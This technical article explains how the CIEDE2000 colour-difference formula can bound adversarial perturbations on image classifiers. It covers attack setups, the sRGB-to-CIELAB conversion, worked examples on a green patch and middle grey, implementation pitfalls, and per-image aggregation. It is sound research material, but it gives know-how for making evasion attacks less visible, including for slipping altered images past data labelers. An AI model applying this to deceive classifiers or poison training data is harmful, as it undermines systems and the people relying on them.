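# Using CIEDE2000 and other perceptual colour-difference measures to limit adversarial image perturbations

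## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually keep such changes small by limiting how much the pixels' red, green and blue (RGB) values can change. But the same numerical change can be obvious in one colour and invisible in another. Measuring perturbations by perceived colour difference might therefore allow them to be larger in RGB without being more visible. The best-known attempt uses CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) that measures how different two colours look.

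*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) starts from the observation that larger perturbations make stronger attacks but tend to be visible. If some large RGB changes aren't visible, an attacker can use them, but a robustness test with a tight RGB limit excludes them.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A classifier takes an image $x$ and computes one score, or logit, for each label it can give. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Here $Z_k(x)$ is the score of label $k$, $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $x' = x + \delta$ is the perturbed image. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies an attack that modifies the input image without changing the trained model as "evasion". The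 modified image is called an adversarial example.

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. This is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face, as NIST explains. The attacker can compute how much a small change in each pixel value would change each score, and adjust the image accordingly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to submit images and see its outputs.

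An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one standard RGB attack needed perturbations more than twice as large when it had a target, so perturbation sizes from the two settings are not directly comparable.

Some attackers want more than a bare error. An image that only just crosses into the wrong class may cross back after mild compression, so they demand a confidence margin $\kappa$:

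$$\max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x') - Z_y(x') \ge \kappa.$$

Zhao and colleagues use margins of 20 and 40. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a margin of 40 makes the wrong label about $10^{17}$ times as probable as the right one. A perturbation transfers when it was made for one model and causes an error in another. This is useful to attackers who can't inspect their target and have to work on a substitute. A wider margin tends to help with transfer but requires a larger perturbation, so making large perturbations less visible would help most here.

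### Two ways to pose the problem

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, write down the two standard problems for an arbitrary distance $D$ between images. One sets a limit $\varepsilon$ and asks for an error inside it:

$$\text{find } \delta \ \text{ such that } \ \arg\max_k Z_k(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ D(x+\delta, x) \le \varepsilon.$$

The other asks for the smallest distance that causes an error:

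$$\min_{\delta} \, D(x+\delta, x) \ \text{ such that } \ \arg\max_k Z_k(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

In both, the pixel values of $x+\delta$ must stay in the valid range, and a targeted attack replaces "$\neq y$" with "$= t$".

The smallest-distance problem is harder than the fixed-limit problem but gives more information. If the smallest distance that causes an error for an image is 0.8, an error is possible only when the limit is at least 0.8. In practice, an algorithm finds a small distance without proving that it is the smallest, so a better attack may find a smaller one. Defence papers mostly use the fixed-limit form. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than fifty of them in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found that nearly all set a limit on an $L_p$ norm, which measures the size of a perturbation from its RGB values.

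However, $D$ does not have to be such a norm in either formula. Replacing it with a colour-difference measure leaves the form of the problem unchanged, though the solution may be a very different image.

### L2 and L∞ on three pixels

An $L_p$ norm treats the perturbation as a plain list of numbers, three per pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is the root of the summed squares. As $p$ grows without bound it becomes the largest single change, which is the $L_\infty$ norm. Take an image of three pixels, so nine values, each between 0 and 255:

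| Change to the image | L2 | L∞ | L2 on a 0–1 scale | L∞ on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value moves by 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| All nine values move by 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| All nine values move by 12 | 36 | 12 | 0.141 | 0.047 |

Changing one of nine values by 12 gives the same L2 norm as changing all nine by 4. An L∞ limit of 12 allows any or all of them to change by 12.

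Comparing published perturbation sizes can be misleading because they may be on different scales. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports everything on a 0–1 scale. Zhao and colleagues report an average L2 of 1.32 and an average L∞ of 8.84 for the same attack. A perturbation's L2 norm can't be smaller than its L∞ norm, so the two figures must be on different scales, evidently 0–1 for L2 and 0–255 for L∞.

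A more basic problem is that the norms don't distinguish between colour channels. In the first row of the table, the value that changed by 12 could be green or blue, and every norm would be the same. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it, but they used the norms from earlier work and left the search for a better metric to others.

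### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers that call a perturbation imperceptible may be making any of these claims:

- It is small in a norm. This is a fact about pixel values, and nobody has to look at the image to establish it.
- It is invisible beside the original. An observer with both images in view can't tell them apart.
- It is unsuspicious when seen alone. An observer who has never seen the original takes the perturbed image for an ordinary one.

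A perturbation with a small enough norm is guaranteed to be invisible. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a step of 1 in 255, which no one can see. The guarantee doesn't hold for larger perturbations, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that the norm can then either overestimate or underestimate how visible a change is. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large in every $L_p$ norm. Two images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very unequally altered. Raising $\varepsilon$ to allow changes that look harmless therefore also allows glaring ones.

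An image that nobody can tell from its original is exactly as unsuspicious as the original, but a visible change can also be unsuspicious. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) discusses attacks that recolour parts of a scene that look natural in many colours, such as a wall in the background. If a white wall is turned pale green, the change is obvious next to the original, but someone who sees only the altered image sees an ordinary green wall. The paper's formal criterion for such attacks therefore doesn't use side-by-side comparison. People rate how modified an image seems, and the average rating for the attacked images has to be within a tolerance $\Delta$ of the average for real images from the same collection. The paper uses $\Delta = 0.2$.

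CIEDE2000 compares two colours, so it bears on the side-by-side claim. The importance of that claim depends on the observer. Gilmer and colleagues note that detection varies with how long observers have and how motivated they are to find a difference. In 2018 they could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable images, though they saw advantages in less visible changes, such as deniability or more time before discovery. Zhao and colleagues suggest two uses: getting perturbed images into training data without the people who label it noticing, and protecting private photographs from unwanted classification. The side-by-side standard probably suits the privacy use better, because the owner has the original and wants the altered copy to look the same.

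### Uniform colour spaces, and why RGB isn't one

A colour space gives every colour a set of coordinates, usually three. It is perceptually uniform if equal distances look equally different everywhere in it, so that a step of a given length from dark blue is as noticeable as a step of the same length from pale yellow. The natural unit for these steps is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that an observer detects at a set rate, often half the time. This threshold is statistical and varies with the observer, the trial and the viewing conditions. In a perfectly uniform space, one threshold would apply to all colours. This makes uniformity attractive for limiting perturbations, because the same numerical limit would allow equally noticeable changes in an image's sky and grass.

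No colour space in common use is completely uniform perceptually. The CIE intended its 1976 space CIELAB, with coordinates for lightness, green–red and blue–yellow, to be uniform, but in the talk *Better than Lab*, Lilley, a technical director of the web standards body W3C, calls it only "mostly" so. CIEDE2000 corrects distances in CIELAB. As a rule of thumb, Rony and colleagues take a CIEDE2000 difference below 1 as imperceptible and one between 1 and 2 as visible on close examination, while Lilley treats anything below 2 as barely visible. These thresholds are for a pair of colours, whereas a photograph has many thousands of pixels.

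In *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996) proposed sRGB, now the standard encoding in most image files, on behalf of Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft. They wanted one simple encoding that monitors, printers and web pages could share, and based it on the average behaviour of computer displays of the time. Its coordinates are related to the amounts of red, green and blue light from a cathode-ray screen by a power curve with an exponent, or gamma, of 2.2.

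That curve does make the scale somewhat more uniform to the eye, and Stokes and colleagues describe the encoded values as nearly uniform. Without it, a middle grey would be encoded as only 46 out of 255, leaving too few steps for the dark tones, and smooth gradients would show visible bands. But the curve works on each channel separately, so it can't make a step in blue as visible as the same step in green.

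Zhao and colleagues take a saturated green patch of 20 × 20 pixels, with RGB values (15, 240, 15), and add random noise between −15 and 15 to the green channel of one copy and the identical noise to the blue channel of another. Both copies have the same L2 norm, roughly 0.7 on the 0–1 scale, and the same L∞ norm. Only the green noise is easy to see. Readers have to judge this by eye, as no observer tests or measurements support it, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. At a gamma of 2.2, green values from 225 to 255 correspond to about 76 to 100 per cent of the screen's maximum green light, while blue values from 0 to 30 correspond to about 0 to 1 per cent of its maximum blue light.

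It is also a favourable colour to pick, because the size of the perturbation that can be hidden depends on the colours already in the picture. On a middle grey of 128, the same noise would make the blue light vary between about 17 and 28 per cent of its maximum.

### The first attacks on a colour-difference formula

Perceptual colour difference is one of several alternatives to RGB norms for measuring the size of a perturbation. Another, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two images region by region in brightness, contrast and pattern. A third, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal features are.

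Researchers used perceptual colour spaces in adversarial attacks a little before they used CIEDE2000. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, searched for images that still cause errors under a range of transformations, and penalised the L2 distance in CIELAB to keep the changes hard to see. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, ran a recolouring attack in the related space CIELUV as well as in RGB. They criticised RGB because its distances correlate only weakly with perceived difference and because it doesn't separate brightness from colour.

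Athalye and colleagues had already penalised straight-line distance in CIELAB, which is the CIE's 1976 colour-difference formula, when Zhao and colleagues posted their paper in November 2019 (revised March 2020). Zhao and colleagues believe theirs is the first work to optimise perturbations directly on a perceptual colour distance, but the new parts were the use of CIEDE2000 and a study of what optimising on such a distance gains. Few others followed at once. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) knew of only a handful of attacks in perceptual colour spaces, and they chose plain CIELAB because CIEDE2000 takes more computation.

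Zhao and colleagues set out to show that an attack which minimises CIEDE2000 differences can make larger RGB changes than one which minimises an RGB norm, without becoming easier to see, and that these larger changes make the perturbation stronger. They also wanted to show that the method can be combined with older ones that hide changes in textured areas. They expected the two approaches to differ little where the perturbation is small to begin with, and more at high confidence margins. They concede that neither kind of perturbation hides well in smooth regions of low saturation.

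## Computing the CIEDE2000 difference between two colours

CIEDE2000 takes two colours in CIELAB coordinates and returns one number, ΔE00. Image files hold sRGB values, so a program must first convert these to linear amounts of red, green and blue light, then to the CIE's XYZ coordinates, and then to CIELAB.

Zhao and colleagues' green patch, with RGB values (15, 240, 15), is a good example for working through all the steps. Within their noise range, the green channel gives the largest colour difference when lowered to 225, and the blue channel when raised to 30.

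### From sRGB to CIELAB

To turn the stored value $v$ of a channel into an amount of light, as a fraction $c$ of the channel's maximum, divide by 255 to get $u = v/255$ and undo the encoding:

$$c = \begin{cases} u/12.92 & \text{if } u \le 0.04045 \\ \left(\dfrac{u+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The straight part of the curve covers only values close to black, and the whole curve stays near a plain gamma of 2.2. In the patch, 240 becomes 0.871 and 15 becomes 0.0048. Lowering green to 225 removes 12 per cent of the screen's maximum green light, while raising blue to 30 adds only 0.8 per cent of its maximum blue light.

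The second conversion is a weighted sum of the linear values $R$, $G$ and $B$:

$$\begin{aligned} X &= 0.4124R + 0.3576G + 0.1805B \\ Y &= 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B \\ Z &= 0.0193R + 0.1192G + 0.9505B \end{aligned}$$

A plain sum works because XYZ, like the linear values, is linear in light intensity. The CSS Working Group explains that the $Y$ coordinate is luminance. Green light contributes about ten times as much to luminance as blue light.

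XYZ dates from 1931. It gives the same coordinates to colours that match, but its designers gave no thought to how different two unmatched colours look. According to the review by Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, equally visible differences can vary in length by a factor of ten on the standard diagram of XYZ colours. CIELAB was an attempt to even this out. It first divides each coordinate by that of a reference white, then compresses the result with a function $f$ that is a cube root except very near black:

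$$L^* = 116 f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - 16, \quad a^* = 500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right], \quad b^* = 200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right]$$

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} t^{1/3} & \text{if } t > 0.008856 \\ 7.787\,t + 16/116 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For sRGB images the usual white is D65, a standard daylight. Rony and colleagues use $X_n = 95.0489$, $Y_n = 100$ and $Z_n = 108.8840$, which must be divided by 100 to fit the sums above. Lightness $L^*$ runs from 0 to 100. The remaining steps mostly use two quantities derived from $a^*$ and $b^*$. Chroma, $C^* = \sqrt{a^{*2} + b^{*2}}$, is the distance from grey, and hue is the angle of the point $(a^*, b^*)$ around grey.

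| RGB colour | L* | a* | b* | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 240, 15), the patch | 83.2 | −81.6 | 78.2 | 113.0 |
| (15, 225, 15), green lowered | 78.5 | −77.6 | 74.3 | 107.5 |
| (15, 240, 30), blue raised | 83.2 | −81.2 | 76.1 | 111.3 |

### Plain distance in CIELAB

The draft standard from the CIE (2007) that defines CIELAB also defines its colour difference, which is ordinary straight-line distance:

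$$\Delta E_{76} = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

Lowering green gives a ΔE76 of 7.3, and raising blue gives 2.2. The green change is therefore more than three times as large in plain CIELAB, although the two are equal under any RGB norm. When a paper credits a result to CIEDE2000, some of the gain may come from switching from RGB to CIELAB rather than from the more elaborate formula.

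The same distance can be split into differences in lightness, chroma and hue instead of $L^*$, $a^*$ and $b^*$. CIEDE2000 uses this split because people are not equally sensitive to the three.

### What was wrong with CIELAB, and how the CIE found out

When the CIE recommended CIELAB in 1976, it generally did not agree well with experiments, but the alternatives were no better. Luo reports that in later, better experiments, the colours that look equally different from a given colour form an ellipse on the plane of $a^*$ and $b^*$. If CIELAB were uniform, they would form a circle, and the circles would be the same size everywhere. The ellipses are very small around grey and grow with chroma. Most point towards grey, but those in the blue region point away from it.

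Luo, Cui and Rigg (2001), in *The development of the CIE 2000 colour-difference formula*, fitted a corrected formula to four sets of such judgements, all on object colours. Luo's review gives their sizes:

- BFD-perceptibility, 2,776 pairs, which merged many earlier studies of paint, textiles and other materials onto one scale.
- Witt, 418 pairs.
- Kim and Nobbs, 307 pairs of glossy acrylic paint samples.
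- RIT–DuPont, 156 pairs, also glossy paint. Observers judged whether each pair differed more or less than a fixed pair of near-greys one CIELAB unit apart.

The developers used only judgements of how large a difference looked. They left out judgements of whether a difference was commercially acceptable, because production costs and customers' opinions affect those.

Luo scores formulas with a measure that is roughly a percentage error. On the four data sets combined, CIELAB scores 56 and CIEDE2000 scores 33. Luo concedes that CIEDE2000 had the advantage of being fitted to these data, but it also ranks first or second on each set alone. The improvement is uneven, with the error falling from 70 to 38 on Witt's pairs but only from 22 to 19 on RIT–DuPont. Luo puts the error in careful measurements and judgements by a panel of twenty or more at about 10 per cent, so much of the remaining disagreement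 can't be due to observer noise.

The current standard, ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2022), lists the viewing conditions for which the formula is meant:

- Light that simulates D65, at 1,000 lux, and observers with normal colour vision.
- A uniform grey background with $L^* = 50$.
- Two samples in direct edge contact, together spanning more than 4° of the visual field.
- Even colour, without any visible pattern.
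- A difference of 0 to 5 CIELAB units.

The standard also covers displays when they simulate reflecting or transmitting objects. The list includes nothing like a photograph with added noise, and Luo identifies the lack of a component for spatial variation in images as an open problem.

### The formula and its five corrections

Take two colours, numbered 1 and 2, in CIELAB. The first correction concerns greys, for which CIELAB understates differences along the green–red axis. CIEDE2000 stretches that axis by a factor $1+G$ that depends on the average chroma $\bar{C}^*$ of the pair:

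$$G = 0.5\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\bar{C}^{*7}}{\bar{C}^{*7} + 25^7}}\right), \qquad a' = (1+G)\,a^*.$$

Near grey, $G$ is 0.5 and differences in $a^*$ count one and a half times. The seventh powers make the stretch fade quickly once chroma passes 25, and on the green patch it is less than one part in 10,000. $L^*$ and $b^*$ stay as they are. Chroma $C'$ and hue angle $h'$ now come from the pair $(a', b^*)$ instead of $(a^*, b^*)$:

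$$C' = \sqrt{a'^2 + b^{*2}}, \qquad h' = \operatorname{atan2}(b^*, a') \ \text{ in degrees, from 0 to 360.}$$

ISO/CIE warn against using these adjusted values as a colour space of their own. They are only steps in the calculation.

Next come three signed differences:

$$\Delta L' = L^*_2 - L^*_1, \qquad \Delta C' = C'_2 - C'_1, \qquad \Delta H' = 2\sqrt{C'_1 C'_2}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\Delta h'}{2}\right).$$

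Here $\Delta h'$ is $h'_2 - h'_1$, with 360° added or subtracted if needed to bring it between −180° and 180°. The square root converts the angle into a distance, since a 10° difference in hue is a larger distance far from grey than close to it.

The formula then divides each difference by a weight. A larger weight means that people notice that kind of difference less at that place in the colour space. Bars stand for the average of the two colours:

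$$S_L = 1 + \frac{0.015(\bar{L} - 50)^2}{\sqrt{20 + (\bar{L} - 50)^2}}, \qquad S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar{C}', \qquad S_H = 1 + 0.015\,\bar{C}'\,T$$

$$\begin{aligned} T = 1 &- 0.17\cos(\bar{h}' - 30^\circ) + 0.24\cos(2\bar{h}') \\ &+ 0.32\cos(3\bar{h}' + 6^\circ) - 0.20\cos(4\bar{h}' - 63^\circ) \end{aligned}$$

$S_L$ corrects the lightness scale. It is smallest at $L^* = 50$, so lightness differences count most for mid-tones and less towards black and white. Luo suggests that this may be due to the backgrounds, because people see differences more sharply between samples that resemble their surroundings. Earlier studies had found that sensitivity was greatest for dark colours, and Luo calls the disagreement a mystery.

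$S_C$ and $S_H$ correct for the growth of the ellipses. In CIELAB, chroma differences between saturated colours are far too large, and hue differences are also too large, but by less. $T$ adjusts the hue weight according to hue.

The last correction is a rotation term for the blue region, where the ellipses tilt:

$$\Delta\theta = 30^\circ \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\bar{h}' - 275^\circ}{25^\circ}\right)^2\right], \quad R_C = 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar{C}'^7}{\bar{C}'^7 + 25^7}}, \quad R_T = -\sin(2\Delta\theta)\,R_C.$$

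It is close to zero except for hues around 275°. The case for it is strong, because ellipses from seven separate studies all tilt in a similar direction. Putting everything together gives

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}.$$

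Because $R_T$ is negative, CIEDE2000 gives a smaller difference when a blue gains chroma and shifts towards purple than when it gains the same amount of chroma and shifts equally far towards cyan. For a strongly saturated blue, the second difference can be twice the first.

The factors $k_L$, $k_C$ and $k_H$ adjust for viewing conditions that differ from the reference conditions. Zhao and colleagues note that the factors are usually 1 in the graphic arts. Textile users of the earlier CIE94 formula set $k_L$ to 2, which halves the weight of lightness. Setting $k_L$ to 2 here would lower the ΔE00 of the green change on the patch from 3.4 to 1.9, so papers that report a ΔE00 should state the factors they used.

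### The green patch, term by term

| | Green lowered by 15 | Blue raised by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness difference ÷ $S_L$ | −4.70 ÷ 1.46 = −3.23 | 0.03 ÷ 1.49 = 0.02 |
| Chroma difference ÷ $S_C$ | −5.57 ÷ 5.96 = −0.94 | −1.75 ÷ 6.05 = −0.29 |
| Hue difference ÷ $S_H$ | 0.06 ÷ 3.23 = 0.02 | 1.26 ÷ 3.27 = 0.38 |
| ΔE76 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| ΔE00 | 3.4 | 0.48 |

The rotation term is practically zero here because the patch's hue is 136°. The green change is seven times as large as the blue one in CIEDE2000 and 3.4 times as large in plain CIELAB.

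After weighting, the green change is almost entirely a change in lightness. Its chroma difference was larger than its lightness difference before weighting, but $S_C$ divides the chroma difference by six. The blue change involves almost no lightness, so the large weights shrink nearly all of it. These figures are consistent with how the two noisy patches look.

### Why grey hides so much less

Now make the same kind of change to a middle grey, (128, 128, 128). Its lightness is 53.6 and its chroma is zero.

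| Change to the grey | New L*, a*, b* | ΔE76 | ΔE00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue raised by 15 | 54.0, 3.1, −8.1 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Green raised by 15 | 57.8, −8.4, 6.2 | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Raising blue by 15 gives a ΔE00 of 7.7 on the grey, about 16 times as large as the 0.48 it gives on the green. Raising blue by a single step on the grey, from 128 to 129, gives about 0.6, more than the 15-step change gives on the green.

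The factor of 16 has two sources of about equal strength. ΔE76 is already four times as large on the grey. There, fifteen steps add 5.9 per cent of the maximum blue light instead of 0.8 per cent, and the cube root in CIELAB, which is steeper for small amounts, makes up only part of the gap. This half has to do with how dark the blue channel is, and not with saturation as such. The weights supply the other factor of four. With $T = 1$ they grow like this:

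| Average chroma | $S_C$ | $S_H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

At a chroma of 100, a pure chroma change must be 5.5 units long to reach a ΔE00 of 1. Near grey, one unit is enough, or two thirds of a unit along the green–red axis, which CIEDE2000 stretches there by a factor of 1.5. An attacker can therefore make much larger RGB changes to saturated colours than to greys while keeping ΔE00 low.

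CIEDE2000 gives less weight to changes in chroma and hue in saturated colours, but not to changes in lightness. $S_L$ doesn't depend on chroma and never exceeds 1.75, so a change in lightness adds nearly as much to ΔE00 in a vivid colour as in a grey of the same lightness. An attack that minimises ΔE00 therefore has to change red, green and blue in combinations that leave lightness almost unchanged.

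### Errors before the formula

The most damaging mistake is to skip the first conversion and use the stored sRGB values, divided by 255, directly in the sums for XYZ. The code still runs and the results look plausible. For the green patch, this mistake gives a ΔE00 of about 1.5 for the green change and 2.6 for the blue change, when the correct values are 3.4 and 0.48. Because the order of the two channels is reversed, an attack built on this code would put its changes into the green channel, where they are more visible.

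Using the wrong white point causes less obvious errors. In a discussion of the W3C's sample code, Lilley (2021) stresses that users have to carry out the steps in the right order themselves, including an adaptation step when two colour spaces have different whites. sRGB has a D65 white, but printing and many photo-editing programs use D50, which is yellower. If a program divides sRGB-derived XYZ values by the D50 white without adapting them, a neutral grey comes out with a chroma of nearly 12. The weights are then those for a mildly saturated colour, and raising blue by 15 on the middle grey gives a difference of about 5.8 instead of 7.7.

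"D65" is ambiguous because its coordinates depend on whether one assumes the CIE's 2° standard observer, for small fields of view, or its 10° observer, for larger ones. Rony and colleagues use the 2° values. Mixing the two sets makes greys very slightly blue, with a chroma of about 0.6, but has little effect on colour differences.

The computed difference is somewhat uncertain even when the code is correct. Image datasets usually don't record how the pictures were captured, so Rony and colleagues assume sRGB with a D65 white point. That is probably right for most photographs from the web, but a particular observer's screen may show different colours.

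### Errors in the hue calculation

Hue is an angle, and angles wrap around. Two reds at 10° and 350° are 20° apart, and their mean hue is 0°. Ordinary averaging gives 180°, which is green. For two such reds with a chroma of 60, the wrong mean makes $S_H$ 1.88 instead of 2.19, so the hue difference counts 16 per cent too much. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, found an error in the mean hue in most of the implementations then on the internet. They also found the official descriptions ambiguous, and settled on this rule:

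$$\bar{h}' = \begin{cases} (h'_1 + h'_2)/2 & \text{if } |h'_1 - h'_2| \le 180^\circ \\ (h'_1 + h'_2 + 360^\circ)/2 & \text{if } |h'_1 - h'_2| > 180^\circ \text{ and } h'_1 + h'_2 < 360^\circ \\ (h'_1 + h'_2 - 360^\circ)/2 & \text{if } |h'_1 - h'_2| > 180^\circ \text{ and } h'_1 + h'_2 \ge 360^\circ \end{cases}$$

A perfect grey has no hue, since its $a'$ and $b^*$ are both zero. By convention, the program sets its hue angle to 0°, sets $\Delta h'$ to zero, and uses the other colour's hue as the mean. The ΔE00 then has only lightness and chroma terms. Greys can cause problems for attacks that use gradients, because the hue angle has no derivative at that point and one grey pixel can produce an invalid number that spreads to the whole image.

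Signs are another source of error. The older formulas used only the squares of the chroma and hue differences, so a programmer who adapts old code may keep only the absolute values of these differences. CIEDE2000 needs the signs because its rotation term multiplies the two differences together. That term is tiny outside the blue region, so the error can go unnoticed for years. It is also easy to mix up degrees and radians, and Jumabayeva (2019), in a one-page summary of the equations, points out that the distinction is significant for the rotation term.

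### Small jumps in the formula itself

Correct code still produces a few sudden jumps, because the formula isn't continuous. Sharma and colleagues trace them to three places.

The largest discontinuity comes from the mean hue. When two colours are on opposite sides of grey, with hues almost 180° apart, the mean hue points halfway between them along the shorter way round. If one colour moves slightly so that the hues are just over 180° apart, the shorter way round is on the other side, and the mean hue flips to the opposite direction. This changes $T$ and the weight of the hue difference.

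One of their examples compares the CIELAB colours (50, 2.49, −0.0010) and (50, −2.49, 0.0010), for which ΔE00 is 7.1792. Changing the last coordinate to 0.0011, a difference no one could see, makes ΔE00 jump to 7.2195.

The second jump occurs because the sign of the hue difference flips at the same 180°. It affects only the rotation term, and Sharma and colleagues judge it negligible compared with the first. The third occurs because $\Delta\theta$ doesn't return to quite the same value after a full turn of 360°. *CIEDE2000 implementation in JavaScript* illustrates this with a pair of reds for which two common versions of the formula give 4.16230 and 4.16228, a difference too small to matter. Netflix's video-quality tool VMAF uses one version, and Sharma's code uses the other.

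Two colours with opposite hues can only be close to each other if both are near grey, which keeps the jumps small. The jump is at most 0.2734 for colours within 5 CIELAB units of each other and at most 0.0119 for colours within 1 unit.

Sharma and colleagues nevertheless warn that the jumps rule out gradient-based design methods, which need a continuous function with a continuous derivative. The attacks use the formula's gradients in this way. The warning is mathematically correct, but jumps of this size probably do little harm to an attack that takes hundreds of small steps and keeps the best image it finds. One remedy they mention is to use the hue of the reference colour instead of the mean hue. The formula would then give different results depending on which colour is the reference, but that might be acceptable in an attack, where the original image is a natural reference.

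### Checking code against published pairs

Sharma and colleagues wrote their paper because the examples published with the formula were an inadequate test of software. Several programs, including early versions of their own, reproduced them all but gave different results for other colours. The paper's table lists 34 pairs of CIELAB colours with the correct ΔE00 and every intermediate value, all to four decimal places and with the three $k$ factors set to 1.

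| Pairs | What they check |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Signs of the chroma and hue differences, on saturated blues |
| 7–16 | Hue angles and mean hue, including greys and opposite hues |
| 17–20 | Large differences, where an error can't pass for rounding |
| 21–24 | Small differences near grey, each with a ΔE00 of exactly 1.0000 |
| 25–34 | The examples published earlier |

The pairs are good for catching particular mistakes. The correct differences for the first three are 2.0425, 2.8615 and 3.4412, but code that uses absolute values returns 1.0000 for all three. In pair 19, the hues are 184° apart with blue between them. Code that subtracts the angles without wrapping gets the wrong sign and returns 21.1 instead of 31.9.

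Sharma maintains a web page with the pairs in a plain text file and reference code in MATLAB and Excel. Each row lists three coordinates for the reference colour, three for the sample and the expected ΔE00. Implementers can test a program by running it on every row and comparing the results with the expected values to the fourth decimal place. A discrepancy in the last place can indicate a mistake that is larger for other colours, even though no observer needs nearly that much precision. Swapping the two colours in each row should not change the results. In *Validation of CIEDE2000 color-difference formula implementation using test data*, Lima (2025) uses the table this way to test the code of a skin-optics package.

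The two hues in each of pairs 10 and 14 are exactly 180° apart, where the formula has a jump. Rounding alone can therefore change the result, particularly at the lower precision common on graphics processors. A result of 7.2195 for pair 10 is not a concern if the other rows agree.

All 34 pairs are given in CIELAB, so a program can pass them all even if its conversion to CIELAB omits the gamma step or uses the wrong white. *Implementation of CIEDE2000* (2013), a set of workshop slides from the International Color Consortium, also gives ten of the pairs in XYZ, which can be used to test the conversion from XYZ to CIELAB. These ten use the D65 white for the 10° observer, (94.811, 100, 107.304), so a program with the usual sRGB white built in will not reproduce their CIELAB values.

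A middle grey tests the conversion from sRGB to CIELAB better than white or black, which come out right even without the gamma step. The grey (128, 128, 128) should have an $L^*$ of 53.6, with $a^*$ and $b^*$ within about 0.01 of zero. An $L^*$ of 76.2 means the gamma step is missing, and a clearly negative $b^*$ means the reference white is wrong.

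## From pixel differences to a limit for a whole image

CIEDE2000 gives one number for each pixel, so comparing a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels with its perturbed copy yields 89,401 numbers. A limit for the whole image needs a rule for combining them, and different rules allow very different perturbations.

### The accumulated difference C2

Zhao and colleagues use the L2 norm again, with one colour difference per pixel in place of three RGB changes. If $\Delta E_i$ is the ΔE00 between pixel $i$ of the original and the same pixel of the perturbed image, the accumulated colour difference over $N$ pixels is

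$$C_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\Delta E_i)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large differences more weight, so one pixel that changes by 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred pixels that change by 1. The total also grows with the number of pixels. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ removes that growth and gives the root-mean-square (RMS) colour difference, a kind of average per pixel:

$$\Delta E_{\text{rms}} = \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

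For a 299 × 299 image, $\sqrt{N}$ is simply 299. The lowest average C2 that Zhao and colleagues report for their targeted attacks is 57.10, or 0.19 per pixel. That looks far too small to see, and it probably would be if every pixel changed by 0.19. But other perturbations have the same total:

| Pixels that change, all equally | ΔE00 of each | RMS | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89,401 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
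| 10% (8,940) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1% (894) | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 0.1% (89) | 6.0 | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0 |

The 89 pixels in the last row would fill a square about nine pixels wide. Their ΔE00 of 6 is not far below the 7.7 from raising blue by 15 on a middle grey, so the square would probably show up as a spot on a plain wall. The same total can therefore result from an invisible change or a visible one. Knowing only that C2 is 57.10, we can infer that the largest difference at any pixel lies between 0.19 and 57.10.

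The perfectly even change in the first row can't occur everywhere in an ordinary image file, because such files store channel values in whole steps. On a middle grey, the smallest possible change is one step in all three channels, which gives a ΔE00 of about 0.4. In an image made entirely of that grey, a perturbation with a C2 of 57.10 would leave at least three quarters of the pixels unchanged.

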